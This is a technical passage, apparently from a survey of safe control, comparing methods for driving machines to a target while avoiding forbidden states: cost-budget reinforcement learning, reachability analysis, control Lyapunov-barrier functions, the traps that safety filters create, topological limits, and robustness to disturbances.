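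For $q = 0.99$, the function must be at least 100 in the forbidden states. By the inequality from the previous section, it rises from 1 to 100 with probability at most 1 per cent, so at least 99 per cent of runs reach the target safely. This bound applies to runs of any length, whereas the per-step failure probabilities of a sampled safety filter add up over a run. The method cannot certify $q = 1$ if there are any forbidden states, and its guarantee ends when a run reaches the target. It requires the dynamics and the probability distribution of the disturbance, and suits tasks where a small, known chance of failure is tolerable.

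### A cost budget as part of the state

So and Fan give up on a certificate and change the optimisation problem. Let $\ell(x)$ be a cost that is zero in the goal set and positive elsewhere, and let $g(x)$ be positive exactly in the forbidden states. For the cart, $g = |p| - 1$. They look for the policy that solves

$$\min_\pi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \ell(x_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_k) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } k.$$

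The undiscounted total cost can be finite only if the cost goes to zero over time, so a policy with a finite total cost brings the system toward the goal set.

A Lagrangian method would multiply violations by a penalty weight $\lambda$. If the constraint allows no violations, $\lambda$ never decreases, because violations can't fall below their limit of zero. Violations may also be unavoidable from some starting states, and then $\lambda$ grows without limit. The violation term eventually dominates the updates, and training becomes unstable.

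So and Fan use the *epigraph form* of the problem, which introduces a cost budget $z$. For each starting state, the algorithm looks for the smallest $z$ with

$$\min_\pi \max\Big\{\max_{k} g(x_k),\;\; \sum_{k} \ell(x_k) - z\Big\} \le 0.$$

The expression is at most zero exactly when some policy is safe and stays within the budget.

Suppose the cart has three routes. A bold route costs 3 but overshoots the track by 0.2 m. A good route costs 5 and stays at least 0.1 m from the ends. A timid route costs 9.5 and stays at least 0.5 m from the ends. With a budget of 4, the maximum of overshoot and cost above budget is 0.2 for the bold route, 1 for the good one and 5.5 for the timid one, so the learner picks the bold route and the cart crashes. With a budget of 5, the good route's maximum falls to 0 and the learner picks it. With a budget of 10, the learner picks the timid route, because both safe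 routes are within budget and the timid one stays farther from the ends. The learner therefore picks the best safe route when the budget is the smallest that allows a safe one.

To solve this step by step, the algorithm treats the remaining budget as an additional state variable. Each step uses up some of it, and the value function $\tilde V$ satisfies

$$z_{k+1} = z_k - \ell(x_k), \qquad \tilde V(x_k, z_k) = \min_{u} \max\big\{g(x_k),\; \tilde V(x_{k+1}, z_{k+1})\big\}.$$

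A modified version of PPO trains a policy on many random states and budgets. The algorithm then searches for the smallest sufficient budget for each of a set of sampled states, and trains a second network to predict it. When the machine runs, this network supplies the budget that the policy uses to choose an action. The budget only shifts one term inside the maximum, so a large budget does not inflate the training updates as a large $\lambda$ does.

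So and Fan compared the method with PPO at three fixed penalty weights, a Lagrangian method, a method that learns a safety certificate along with the policy, and a learned CLBF. The table shows results for three of their simulated systems. The double integrator had limits on position and speed. A one-legged hopping robot with 12 state variables had to move its torso to a given place without falling or tilting too far. An F-16 model with 17 state variables and four controls had to settle at an altitude between 50 and 150 feet while staying in a corridor 400 feet wide. "Settled" means the machine was in the goal set for the last 50 steps of the run.

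| Method | Double integrator: safe / settled | Hopper: safe / settled | F-16: safe / settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 55% / 100% | 0% / 89.3% | 0% / 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 61% / 100% | 67.6% / 66.1% | 65.7% / 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 100% / 100% | 3.7% / 8.7% | 0% / 9.2% |
| Lagrangian method | 100% / 100% | 72.4% / 8.7% | 82.7% / 1.2% |
| Learned safety certificate | 100% / 18.2% | 0% / 8.4% | not tested |
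| CLBF with quadratic program | 96% / 18.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Cost budget | 100% / 100% | 83.3% / 84.3% | 82.3% / 84.3% |

On the double integrator, a well-chosen penalty and the Lagrangian method did as well as the cost budget, but on the larger systems they did worse. On the F-16, the Lagrangian method was just as safe as the budget method but almost never settled, which is why So and Fan report a 70-fold increase in the share of runs that settle. Compared with PPO with a penalty weight of 1, a stronger baseline, the budget method gained 17 percentage points in safety and 10 in settling. As expected, with the budget fixed at 1.8, the F-16 was safe in 85.6 per cent of runs but settled in only 2.2 per cent, like the timid route in the example.

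So and Fan report the F-16's safety and settling rates separately, so the share of runs that achieved both could be anywhere between 67 and 82 per cent. They drew the starting states at random from a box, and some of the failures may come from states from which no policy could have kept the aircraft safe. Nobody knows how many, because the largest safe region of the model is unknown.

Different training methods may explain why the CLBF did poorly for So and Fan but worked for Du and colleagues. The version that So and Fan tested needs samples from the safe region, which they assume to be unknown, and they gave it only a small area around the equilibrium points. Its training loss can also fall without the function improving. Multiplying a faulty function by a small number reduces every measured violation without correcting any of them, and the function ends up nearly flat around the goal.

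The trained policies have no guarantees. An existing theorem shows that the optimal policy stabilises the machine when there are no safety constraints, but So and Fan leave the constrained case to future work. Their training also applies a small discount to the total cost, which makes a finite total weaker evidence of convergence. The dynamics include no disturbance. Ganai and colleagues list the method as the only stabilise-avoid method in their comparison. It is a good choice for a machine with many state variables and a simulator without usable equations, such as the F-16 model with its lookup tables. Its policies still need a separate check or a safety filter.

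### Exact solutions for small machines

In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2025) prove what So and Fan only observe, and include worst-case disturbances. They extend Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and divide the problem into two steps.

In the first step they find where the machine can stay. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from the target point minus the deviation that the worst disturbance makes unavoidable. They compute

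$$V_\theta(x) = \sup_{d}\,\inf_{u}\,\sup_{t \ge 0}\; e^{\theta t}\, r\big(x(t)\big),$$

where the disturbance $d$ can respond instantly to the action $u$. The growing factor $e^{\theta t}$ makes this infinite unless $r$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\theta t}$. A finite value therefore means that the machine can converge to the smallest set in which any controller can hold it. The largest set of the form $\{V_\theta \le \text{constant}\}$ that fits inside the original target becomes the new target.

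In the second step they find every state from which the machine can reach the new target safely. Let $\bar V$ be $V_\theta$ shifted so that it is negative exactly in the new target, and capped at a positive value. Then

$$V_{\text{SA}}(x) = \sup_{d}\,\inf_{u}\,\inf_{t \ge 0}\; \max\Big\{e^{-\gamma t}\,\bar V\big(x(t)\big),\; \max_{\tau \le t} e^{-\gamma \tau} g\big(x(\tau)\big)\Big\}$$

is negative exactly in the states from which the machine can reach its target and settle there without entering a forbidden state. This requires that the target itself contains no forbidden states. The controller first steers to the new target and then switches to the stabilising controller from the first step.

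Discounting does not change the sign of the value here, because $e^{-\gamma t}$ is always positive. By contrast, the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues mixes in the current margin, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it gave a positive value to a cart that could not avoid failure.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that always drives at speed 1, turns at a limited rate and drifts under disturbances of up to 0.2 in each direction. The target was a disc of radius 1 behind several obstacles. The car cannot stop, so the target contains no equilibrium, and a policy that only reaches the target could drive straight through it. But the car can keep circling inside the target, because its tightest turn has a radius of 0.32. With discount rates of 1.5 and 3, the controllers brought the car to the target safely, and the stabilising one kept it there.

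The discount rate affects the computation but not the theory. The solver took 76 seconds at a rate of 1.5 and 1.9 seconds at 10,000. At rates of 5 and above, the computed values oscillated near the obstacles, and the edge of the region became inaccurate. At very high rates, the solver may also stop before it has found the whole region.

These results used a grid of about 156,000 points for three state variables, and no reinforcement learning. Six variables at the same resolution would need about $10^{11}$ points. The method is therefore the best choice for a small machine with known dynamics, and it can provide a reference solution for testing learned policies. A learned Lyapunov function could replace $V_\theta$ if the target contains a known equilibrium, but the guarantee would depend on that function being valid.

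A machine that follows the slope of $V_{\text{SA}}$ alone could remain in the region and postpone its arrival forever, so Li and colleagues also store the value function for many time horizons. In *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, Meng and Liu (2026) similarly object that a discounted stabilise-avoid value function identifies a safe set but provides no feedback law that guarantees arrival.

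They instead derive a CLBF from a single equation. It extends Zubov's method from the previous section with a running cost that grows without limit near the forbidden states, so any route that touches them has an infinite total cost. The solution is below 1 exactly in the states from which some control brings the machine safely to the target, and at least 1 everywhere else, including the forbidden states. The solution therefore certifies the largest possible region and yields a feedback law that keeps the machine safe and brings it to the target.

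The theorem requires known dynamics that are linear in the action, no disturbances and no limit on the size of the action, which excludes the cart. It also assumes that near the forbidden states some action always satisfies both the Lyapunov and barrier conditions. The function may have kinks, and the policy may have to jump between actions. Meng and Liu suggest solving the equation with neural networks, which other researchers have used for similar equations without safety constraints.

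## Why the two requirements can conflict

For some machines, no action near the forbidden states meets both the Lyapunov and barrier conditions, contrary to Meng and Liu's assumption. In other cases, every state has a safe route to the target, but the controller gets stuck because of its design or because its action varies continuously with the state.

### A trap behind an obstacle

Picture a point that can move in any direction in a plane, so that $\dot x = u$ with $x = (x_1, x_2)$ in metres. The target is the origin, and the controller heads straight for it by proposing $a = -x$. In the way is an elliptical obstacle centred at $(3, 0)$, with a half-width of 1 m towards the target and a half-height of $b$. A natural barrier function is

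$$h(x) = (x_1 - 3)^2 + \frac{x_2^2}{b^2} - 1,$$

which is negative inside the obstacle. A safety filter changes the proposal as little as possible to satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$.

At the point $(4, 0)$, in the middle of the obstacle's far side, $h = 0$ and $\nabla h = (2, 0)$. The proposal $(-4, 0)$ points straight into the obstacle and would make $h$ fall at a rate of 8, so the filter adds $\tfrac{8}{4}(2, 0) = (4, 0)$, making the velocity zero. The point stays where it is, safe but 4 m from the target, like the cart at the end of its track.

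How much this matters depends on what happens nearby. Slightly above $(4, 0)$ the edge of the obstacle is tilted, and its direction is about $(-x_2/b^2,\, 1)$. The filter removes the part of the proposal that points into the obstacle and leaves the part along the edge, so the point slides at the rate

$$\dot x_2 \approx (-4)\Big(-\frac{x_2}{b^2}\Big) - x_2 = \Big(\frac{4}{b^2} - 1\Big)x_2.$$

If $b$ is below 2, a small deviation from the axis grows, and the point slides round the obstacle to the target. If $b$ is above 2, the deviation shrinks and the point returns to $(4, 0)$. The decay rate $\alpha$ does not appear in this formula and only determines how fast the point approaches the edge.

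The threshold comes from comparing two curves at $(4, 0)$. The obstacle's edge curves there like a circle of radius $b^2$, and the points 4 m from the target form a circle of radius 4. If $b^2 > 4$, the edge is flatter than that circle, so $(4, 0)$ is closer to the target than the neighbouring points on the edge, and a controller that always reduces its distance to the target slides along the edge to $(4, 0)$.

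For a round obstacle with $b = 1$, the point gets stuck only if it starts exactly on the axis behind the obstacle. With $b = 3$, the trap attracts every point on the far edge up to 2.78 m above or below the axis. If the filter intervenes only at the edge, the point gets stuck whenever it starts behind the obstacle within about 39 degrees of the axis, at any distance, which covers more than a fifth of all directions.

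### Adding a Lyapunov constraint

The program of the previous section, which combines the barrier constraint with a softened Lyapunov constraint, has the same problem. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved this for the point that moves freely. It can come to rest on the edge only where the slopes of the two functions are parallel, $\nabla V = c\,\nabla h$ with $c \ge 0$. The rest point attracts nearby states if

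$$t^\top (H_V - c\,H_h)\,t > 0 \quad \text{for every direction } t \text{ along the edge},$$

where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives. (The theorem asks for this in all directions, but the proof uses only those along the edge.) For the ellipse and $V = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$, $c$ is 2 and the condition becomes $1 - 4/b^2 > 0$, so the threshold is again $b = 2$.

Because the condition involves $V$ as well as $h$, even a round obstacle can trap trajectories. In a simulation by Reis and colleagues, the obstacle was a circle of radius 1.5 centred at $(0, 3)$, and the Lyapunov function was $V = 3x_1^2 + \tfrac12 x_2^2$. At the top of the circle, $c$ is 3 and the second derivatives along the edge are 6 for $V$ and 1 for $h$, so the condition holds because $6 - 3 \times 1$ is positive. Even a trajectory that started at $(4, 4)$, well away from the obstacle, failed to reach the target.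 With the round function $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, the same rest point would repel trajectories, since $1 - 3 \times 1$ is negative.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) shows that penalising the slack more heavily often fails to solve this problem. If the slopes are parallel at a rest point on the edge, and the machine's own motion does not carry it away from the edge, the rest point exists whatever the size of the penalty.

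A larger penalty on the slack can bring rest points in the interior of the region closer to the target, as it did for the cart. In the example $\dot x = x + u$, the machine drifts away from the target without control. The program minimises the action, and close to the target the penalty for slack is almost zero, so the controller does too little to stop the drift. With a penalty of $\tfrac12 p s^2$ on the slack $s$, the machine comes to rest on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2/p}$, or 45 cm for $p = 10$.

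In another example, the system settled away from the target with all three penalties tested. It stopped at the edge of the region with the smallest penalty and inside the region with the other two.

Tan and Dimarogonas therefore start from a controller that already stabilises the machine and use the program to find the smallest change to its action that satisfies the constraints. This removes all the undesired equilibria in the interior and one type on the edge, and makes the target attract nearby states. The trap behind the ellipse remains, however. At $(4, 0)$, moving left would help satisfy the Lyapunov constraint but would violate the barrier constraint, so the best permitted velocity is still zero.

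*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) treats the safety filter and the program with a Lyapunov constraint as special cases of one formula, and extends the analysis to several obstacles. At a rest point, the combined push from the active barriers cancels the motion the controller would otherwise produce. Two walls that meet in a pocket that opens away from the target can therefore trap a machine that would slide past either wall alone. The paper describes guaranteeing both safety and arrival at the target as "still an open problem".

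### What a hole in the region rules out

These traps belong to particular controllers, but a more general limit applies when the safe region has a bounded hole, a patch of forbidden states surrounded by safe ones. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) uses an earlier argument by Braun and Kellett to show that no locally Lipschitz policy can then keep the machine in the region and also bring it to the target from every state there. A policy is locally Lipschitz if its action never changes infinitely fast from one state to the next.

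A pair of functions $V$ and $h$ is *strictly compatible* if, at every state in the region except the target, a single action satisfies both conditions with some margin. Designers can construct a smooth, safe and stabilising policy from such a pair or from a CLBF. No such policy exists for a region with a hole, so neither joint certificate can exist there.

The reason is easiest to see with a loop of starting states around the obstacle, all moving at once under the policy. A continuous policy keeps neighbouring states together, so the loop can stretch and bend but cannot tear. If every state converged to the target, the loop would end up inside a tiny disc around the target, beside the obstacle. But the loop cannot shrink into that disc without passing over the obstacle, so some state on it must crash or fail to arrive. In three dimensions, a sphere of starting states around the obstacle replaces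 the loop.

*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (Matias and Silvestre, 2025) gives the equivalent result for regions of attraction. Under a continuous policy, a region of attraction can always be smoothly deformed into the whole of space, so it has no holes and cannot include the entire edge of a bounded obstacle.

An unbounded hole can cause the same problem. A pillar that runs from floor to ceiling is not surrounded by safe states on all sides, but a loop around it still cannot shrink to a point within the safe region. This remains true when inertia is included. A drone's state then includes its velocity, and the forbidden states are all those with a position inside the pillar, at any speed, so a loop of hovering states around the pillar still cannot shrink to a point. The cart's safe region has no hole, so the cart avoids this particular problem.

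Mestres and Cortés also prove that an unbounded safe region has no CLBF, unless it is the whole space. Their definition requires every level of the function to enclose a bounded set, which is impossible if the edge of the region extends to infinity. This result matters less in practice, because a compatible pair may still exist for such a region, and a designer can choose to certify only a bounded part of it.

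### Each possible, but not both

A region without a hole can also make the combined task impossible. Mestres and Cortés construct a machine with two state variables and one action,

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 u.$$

The system's state can move only along a straight line through the target. A positive action moves it towards the target, and a negative one moves it away. Keeping it in any region is trivial, because $u = 0$ stops it, and bringing it to the target is just as easy with $u = 1$.

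Now suppose that near $(0, 5)$ the edge of the region follows a circle of radius 1 centred at $(-1, 5)$. The wire through $(0, 5)$ is vertical and touches this circle only at that point, so the bead leaves the region as soon as it moves in either direction. It can therefore reach the target only by leaving the region. The region has a valid CLF and a valid CBF, but no strictly compatible pair.

Meng and Liu find the same possibility when they describe the edge of the set of states from which a machine can settle safely. A state on that edge may be at the limit of where the machine can reach the target, or at the limit of where it can stay safe. In the third case, the machine can do either from that state, but never both with the same sequence of actions. Their assumption about the Lyapunov and barrier conditions excludes this third case. They say the assumption's necessity "remains unproven",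 although they know of no counterexample. If the assumption were unnecessary, their certificate might cover machines that the theorem now leaves out.

For dynamics that are linear in the action, $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$, a designer can check the edge of a bounded region for conflicts. Mestres and Cortés look for states on the edge where $G^\top\nabla V = \kappa\, G^\top\nabla h$ with $\kappa > 0$. There, any push that lowers $V$ also lowers $h$. The action must add at least $-\nabla h \cdot F$ to the rate of change of $h$, since otherwise the machine leaves the region. If it adds exactly that much, the result is

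$$\dot V = \nabla V \cdot F - \kappa\, \nabla h \cdot F.$$

If this is negative at every such state and the action can influence $h$ there, a compatible pair exists. For the point behind the ellipse, $F$ is zero, so $\dot V$ is zero at $(4, 0)$ and the test fails.

Two more of their results give conditions under which certificates do exist. If a locally Lipschitz policy keeps the machine in a closed, bounded region and brings it to the target from every state there, then a compatible pair exists, although it may not be strictly compatible. For unbounded regions, they prove the same with a weaker barrier condition that allows $h$ to fall faster at greater distances from the target. So when such a policy exists for a bounded region, any failure to find a certificate is due to the search method.

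The other result guarantees that a CLBF and a strictly compatible pair exist, without assuming that a single policy can both keep the state in the region and bring it to the target. It requires the region to be closed and bounded, and a function $h$ that tends to minus infinity far from the region. It also requires one policy that makes $h$ rise everywhere on the region's edge, and another that brings every state in the region to the target, possibly by an unsafe route.

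These conditions are not sufficient. For example, a point might move freely in a disc of radius 5 m around the target, with a round obstacle inside the disc. One policy can push the point away from the disc's edge and the obstacle, and another can head straight for the target, so all the conditions hold. But the theorem about holes rules out a single policy that does both. At the very least, the region must also have no holes.

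### One function or two

Some methods in the previous section learn a separate CLF and CBF, while others learn a single CLBF. *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* (Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2025) shows that, for a bounded region, both approaches can solve the same problems. Under the paper's assumptions, a strictly compatible CLF and CBF exist exactly when a single smooth function certifies both safety and stability.

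If $W$ equals 1 on the edge of the region and, at every state except the target, some action lowers it, then $V = W$ and $h = 1 - W$ form a strictly compatible pair, because any action that lowers $V$ raises $h$. For the cart's certificate in the previous section, the matching barrier function is $h = 1.25 - V$.

The other direction needs more assumptions. The dynamics must be smooth and linear in the action, and the region must be closed and bounded with the target in its interior. Some action must lower $V$ at every state other than the target, in the region and a little beyond it. On the region's edge, the same action must also raise $h$. Close to the target, either arbitrarily small actions must be enough to lower $V$, or a linear controller must be able to stabilise the machine while lowering $V$.

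Quartz and colleagues then combine the suitable actions from many small neighbourhoods into one smooth policy. Under this policy, each route into the target crosses the edge of the region exactly once. They take an ordinary Lyapunov function for the policy and divide its value at each state by its value where the route through that state crosses the edge. The resulting function equals 1 everywhere on the edge and decreases along every route.

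Their example has one state variable, $\dot x = -x$, and the safe region runs from $-2$ to 1. The usual Lyapunov function $x^2/2$ treats both sides alike, so none of its levels matches the region. Dividing by its value at 1 for positive states, and at $-2$ for negative ones, gives

$$W(x) = x^2 \;\text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad W(x) = \tfrac14 x^2 \;\text{ for } x < 0,$$

which equals 1 at both ends.

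If no single smooth function can certify a bounded region, every pair of functions will conflict somewhere. Splitting the certificate into two functions may make training easier, but it doesn't let one prove more.

The theorems in this section all assume that the action can be as large as necessary. A real motor has limited force, which creates further conflicts. In the cart example of the previous section, full braking was the only safe action at one state on the edge, and $V$ still rose.

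### Making the trap repel

A designer can often turn an attracting rest point into a repelling one by reshaping the Lyapunov function. For the ellipse, take $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + \lambda x_2^2)$ and let the controller follow its slope, $a = (-x_1, -\lambda x_2)$. The sliding speed near $(4, 0)$ becomes

$$\dot x_2 \approx \Big(\frac{4}{b^2} - \lambda\Big)x_2.$$

With $b = 3$, any $\lambda$ below $4/9$ makes the rest point repel. With $\lambda = 1/4$, the only other rest point is the target, so the point gets past the obstacle unless it starts exactly on the axis behind it. However, the controller now takes four times as long to correct a sideways distance.

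*On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) turns this into a general procedure. The procedure computes a Lyapunov function that creates no attracting rest points, and switches smoothly to it only in certain parts of the state space. It handles several obstacles, but $V$ and the barrier functions must be quadratic. The machine must also either have linear dynamics, or have no motion of its own and enough actuators to move in every direction.

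Changing the filter can have the same effect. Suppose it minimises $q(w_1 - a_1)^2 + (w_2 - a_2)^2$, so that a large $q$ shifts its correction towards the sideways motion. The sliding speed is then about $(4q/b^2 - 1)\,x_2$, and for $b = 3$ any $q$ above 2.25 makes the rest point repel. The training method of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, adjusts weights of this kind, which may be one reason it removed the traps in their tests.

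Because of the theorem about holes, all these changes still leave at least one starting point from which the system fails to reach the target. Many designers accept this, because the set of such points usually has zero area. Navigation functions, an older method that Matias and Silvestre review, guarantee arrival from almost all starting points when the obstacles are round. They mostly apply to machines whose controller sets the velocity directly.

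A guarantee that covers almost all starts is weaker when there are disturbances. Suppose a sideways push of up to 0.1 m/s acts on the point behind the obstacle. For the round obstacle with $b = 1$, deviations grow at a rate of 3 per second, so the push can hold the point in place if it is within about 3 cm of the axis. With $b = 3$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, the rate is 0.19 per second and the distance rises to half a metre. With the weighted filter and $q = 4$, it is 13 cm. The failing starts now fill a strip, so the policy no longer meets a requirement that must hold for every disturbance within the bound.

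Reis and colleagues instead propose rotating the Lyapunov function about the target while the machine moves. They start with an elongated function, treat its angle as an additional state, and add a constraint that stops its slope from lining up with the slope of $h$ near the edge. All the simulated trajectories they show reached the target.

They prove that no rest points remain on the edge when the obstacles are convex, but not that the system reaches the goal. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that the theorem assumes without proof that the enlarged program has a solution. The loop argument applies here too, since the position and the angle change continuously together. If the program always has a solution and that solution is continuous, the system must still fail to reach the goal from some starting state, perhaps by circling forever. Matias and Silvestre do warn of unwanted oscillations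 with this method.

### Letting the policy jump

To reach the target from every start, the policy has to be discontinuous, sending some neighbouring states around opposite sides of the obstacle. A simple rule is to pass above the obstacle when $x_2 \ge 0$ and below it otherwise. With perfect measurements, no state gets stuck. With noisy ones, the controller may keep switching between the two routes near the axis $x_2 = 0$ and drive the point into the same trap as a continuous policy would.

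A controller with memory avoids this by storing its current choice of side and changing it only after the state has moved clearly into the other half. Control engineers call such a controller hybrid because it combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

Matias and Silvestre build a hybrid controller and prove that it reaches the goal from every starting point outside a convex polytope, a flat-faced shape that encloses the obstacle. The controller considers only one face at a time and stays on its outer side. The forbidden side of a single face is a half-space, and excluding it leaves no hole in the safe region, so a compatible pair is available. The controller heads for an intermediate target and, when it gets close, switches to the next face and target.

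With a rectangle around the ellipse, for instance, a machine behind the obstacle could head for a point beyond one of the far corners, go along the top, and then turn towards the origin. Constructing the two functions step by step extends the proof to machines with inertia.

For $b = 3$, replacing the ellipse with the smallest upright rectangle around it enlarges the forbidden area by 27 per cent. A polytope with more faces would enlarge it less. The designer also has to find the polytope and the order of the targets, which is easy for one obstacle in a plane but much harder for a forbidden set in twelve dimensions.

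Meng and Liu allow jumps in a different way, by not requiring the certificate to be smooth. They argue that this requirement is too strict for several reasons. A smooth certificate requires a continuous stabilising policy, and some machines have none even in an empty space. The standard example is a wheeled robot that cannot move sideways. Bounded obstacles also rule out smooth certificates, by the loop argument, and the geometry of the region can rule them out even without a bounded obstacle.

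For example, the routes above and below the round obstacle are equally good from a point on the axis behind it. A function based on the cost of the best route, like the one from the Zubov equation, therefore has a kink there, and the policy jumps from one route to the other. The function has no single slope at the kink, so the condition has to hold for a proximal subgradient instead, which is the slope of a parabola that touches the function from below. The policy has no built-in memory, so noise near the kink remains a practical problem. The Zubov equation is also difficult to solve for a large machine.

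### What learning can change

Learning is most useful against traps that come from the design. Training can adjust the shape of $V$, the weights in the filter and the proposed action, and a simulator shows at once when a machine comes to rest in the wrong place. The choice of what to adjust matters. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar mention a method that uses neural networks to predict how long a machine will be stuck and changes the barrier's decay function $\alpha$ accordingly. For the ellipse, this could alter the route but could not make the rest point repel the machine, because $\alpha$ does not affect the sliding speed.

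A hole in the region is harder to overcome, since the usual neural-network policies are continuous. More training cannot make such a policy reach the target from every start around an obstacle, and it cannot produce a smooth CLBF that is valid in the whole region. A training loop that stops only when the verifier finds no counterexample would therefore never end. Random tests may still find no failures, because the failing starts can have zero area and random sampling would almost never pick one. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, with five obstacles, every sampled trajectory succeeded, which is consistent with the theorem.

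A network can approximate a jump with a very steep response. If the policy behind the obstacle adds a sideways speed of $\tanh(50x_2)$ m/s, the push of 0.1 m/s can hold the point only within about 2 mm of the axis. But a steep policy is harder to verify. For example, the grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues needs a finer grid when the policy can change more sharply.

It may be better to forbid a thin strip behind the obstacle, so that the remaining region has no hole. A continuous policy can then have a complete certificate for that region, though starting states in the strip lose their guarantee. A learner with memory could keep the strip, but its certificate would have to cover the remembered choice as well as the physical state.

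No policy can meet both requirements for the bead at $(0, 5)$, or for a cart on the wrong side of a forbidden stretch of track. The designer has to leave such states out of the region or change the machine. Learning can help estimate where these states are, as it does for the safe region, but the estimate can be wrong in the same ways.

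## Checking a policy against disturbances, model error and untested states

Many of the guarantees described so far hold only for a machine that behaves exactly as its model predicts. A real cart meets slopes and draughts, its motor is weaker or slower than specified, and its sensors are slightly inaccurate. Judging a claimed solution requires knowing how much disturbance and error the guarantee allows for, and whether the evidence covers every state or only the tested ones.

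### What a push does to the cart

Suppose an unknown push $d$ of up to 0.2 m/s² acts on the cart. In the worst case, it pushes outwards while the cart brakes, which leaves 0.8 m/s² of braking. The stopping distance grows from $v^2/2$ to $v^2/1.6$, and the top safe speed at $p = 0.5$ m falls from 1.0 to 0.894 m/s. A cart that passes this point at the old limit of 1.0 m/s can overshoot the end of the track by 12.5 cm.

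With a bound $\bar d$ on the push, the area of the largest safe region is

$$\frac{16}{3}\sqrt{1-\bar d}.$$

For $\bar d = 0.2$ this is 4.77, a loss of 11 per cent. A designer who cautiously assumes 0.5 gets only 3.77, which leaves the learner less room than it needs. Assuming too little is worse, because if the designer assumes 0.1 and the real push reaches 0.2, the cart may pass $p = 0.5$ m at 0.949 m/s and overshoot by 6 cm.

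Data alone are rarely enough to set the bound. If the pushes are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one has a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the largest of the previous 999. At 200 steps per second, a thousand steps take five seconds. Designers therefore need either a physical reason for the bound, such as the steepest slope the track can have, or a generous margin.

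The push also keeps the cart from stopping exactly at the midpoint. Under $u = -p - v$, a constant push again leaves the cart at rest, this time at $p = 0.2$ m. A push that reverses every 3.6 seconds, in time with the cart's own swing, drives the cart farther, up to 0.28 m from the midpoint.

A stiffer policy, $u = -100p - 10v$, reduces the constant offset to 2 mm, but the motor then reaches its limit whenever the cart is at rest more than 1 cm from the target. A controller that also adds up past position errors can cancel a constant push completely, but no controller can cancel a push that changes unpredictably. Robust settling therefore usually means settling within some distance of the target, and a claim of robust settling is incomplete without that distance.

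### Certificates that allow for a push

A robust control barrier function has to satisfy its condition for the worst push:

$$\min_{|d| \le \bar d} \dot h(x,u,d) \ge -\alpha\,h(x).$$

With the earlier choice $h = 1 - p - v^2/2$, the worst push lowers $\dot h$ by $0.2v$. On the edge of the region the condition would demand $u \le -1.2$, which the motor cannot deliver. The designer has to shrink the region first, with $h = 1 - p - v^2/1.6$. For a cart moving right, the condition then becomes

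$$u \le \frac{0.8\,\alpha h}{v} - 1,$$

and full braking satisfies it everywhere in the new region. At 0.5 m and 0.8 m/s with $\alpha = 1$, the action may be at most $-0.9$, compared with $-0.775$ without a push.

The other option is to keep the original filter and let the machine stray a little outside the region. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) assume that the barrier condition also holds in a band outside the region, where it forces $h$ to rise. In that band $-h$ acts as a Lyapunov function, so a machine that has left the region returns to it. If a disturbance is small enough and fades to zero at the region's edge, the region remains invariant. If it is small but persistent, the larger set where $h \ge -\gamma(\bar d)$ is invariant instead, where $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$.

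A simpler cart, whose motor sets its velocity directly, shows how much larger that region is. Let $\dot p = u + d$, where the push $d is at most 0.2 m/s, and let the filter enforce $u \le \alpha(1-p)$. The position can reach $1 + 0.2/\alpha$, which is 20 cm beyond the limit for $\alpha = 1$ and 4 cm for $\alpha = 5$. The designer can move the limit inwards by that distance. This does not work for the accelerating cart with its largest safe region, because no available action satisfies the filter's condition outside that region.

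Input-to-state stability makes the same kind of allowance for settling. One version that suits automatic checking appears in Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on proving properties of learned controllers. At every step the Lyapunov function loses at least a share $\kappa$ of its value, and the disturbance adds back at most $\nu$:

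$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k) + \nu, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad V(x_k) \le (1-\kappa)^k\,V(x_0) + \frac{\nu}{\kappa}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.02$, the first term decays to zero and $V$ ends up no higher than about $\nu/\kappa = 0.2$. If $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$, a machine that starts where $V \le \rho$ stays there.

In continuous time, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) requires $V$ to fall under every permitted push at all states further than $\mu$ from the target. It adds the worst effect of the push to the usual rate of change, as in the earlier calculation for the cart's certificate $V = 1.5p^2 + pv + v^2$. If the push is doubled to 0.2 m/s², the distance from the target beyond which $V$ is sure to fall also doubles, to 0.447. The cart therefore ends up where $V \le 0.362$, a set that reaches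 54 cm from the midpoint. This bound is valid, but it is about twice the true worst-case distance of 28 cm.

Wei and colleagues apply the same mathematics to model error. They write the true dynamics as the model plus a mismatch, and treat the mismatch as a disturbance if it has a proven bound. The guarantee is only as strong as that bound, so if the bound comes from a statistical fit and holds with 95 per cent probability, the guarantee also holds with 95 per cent probability.

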